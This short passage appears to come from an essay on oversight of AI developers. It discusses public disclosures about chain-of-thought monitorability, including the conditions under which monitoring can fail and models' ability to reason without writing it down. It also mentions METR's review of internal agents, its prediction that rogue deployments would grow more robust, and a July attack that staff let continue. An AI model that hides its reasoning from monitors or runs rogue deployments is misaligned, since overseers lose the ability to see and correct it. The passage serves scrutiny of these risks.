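Outsiders would also need regular disclosures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as dependent on five conditions, any of which can fail, and proposes an indicator for each. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every leading developer to report publicly how its models' ability to reason without writing changes as they get better at predicting text. So far OpenAI has done so.

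METR tentatively planned to repeat its review of internal agents in late 2026. A second review could test METR's prediction that rogue deployments would become more robust. The review would be more informative if no company could withdraw unnoticed. An outside investigator could also ask the staff who handled the first alert about the July attack what they knew, whom they told and why they let the test continue.
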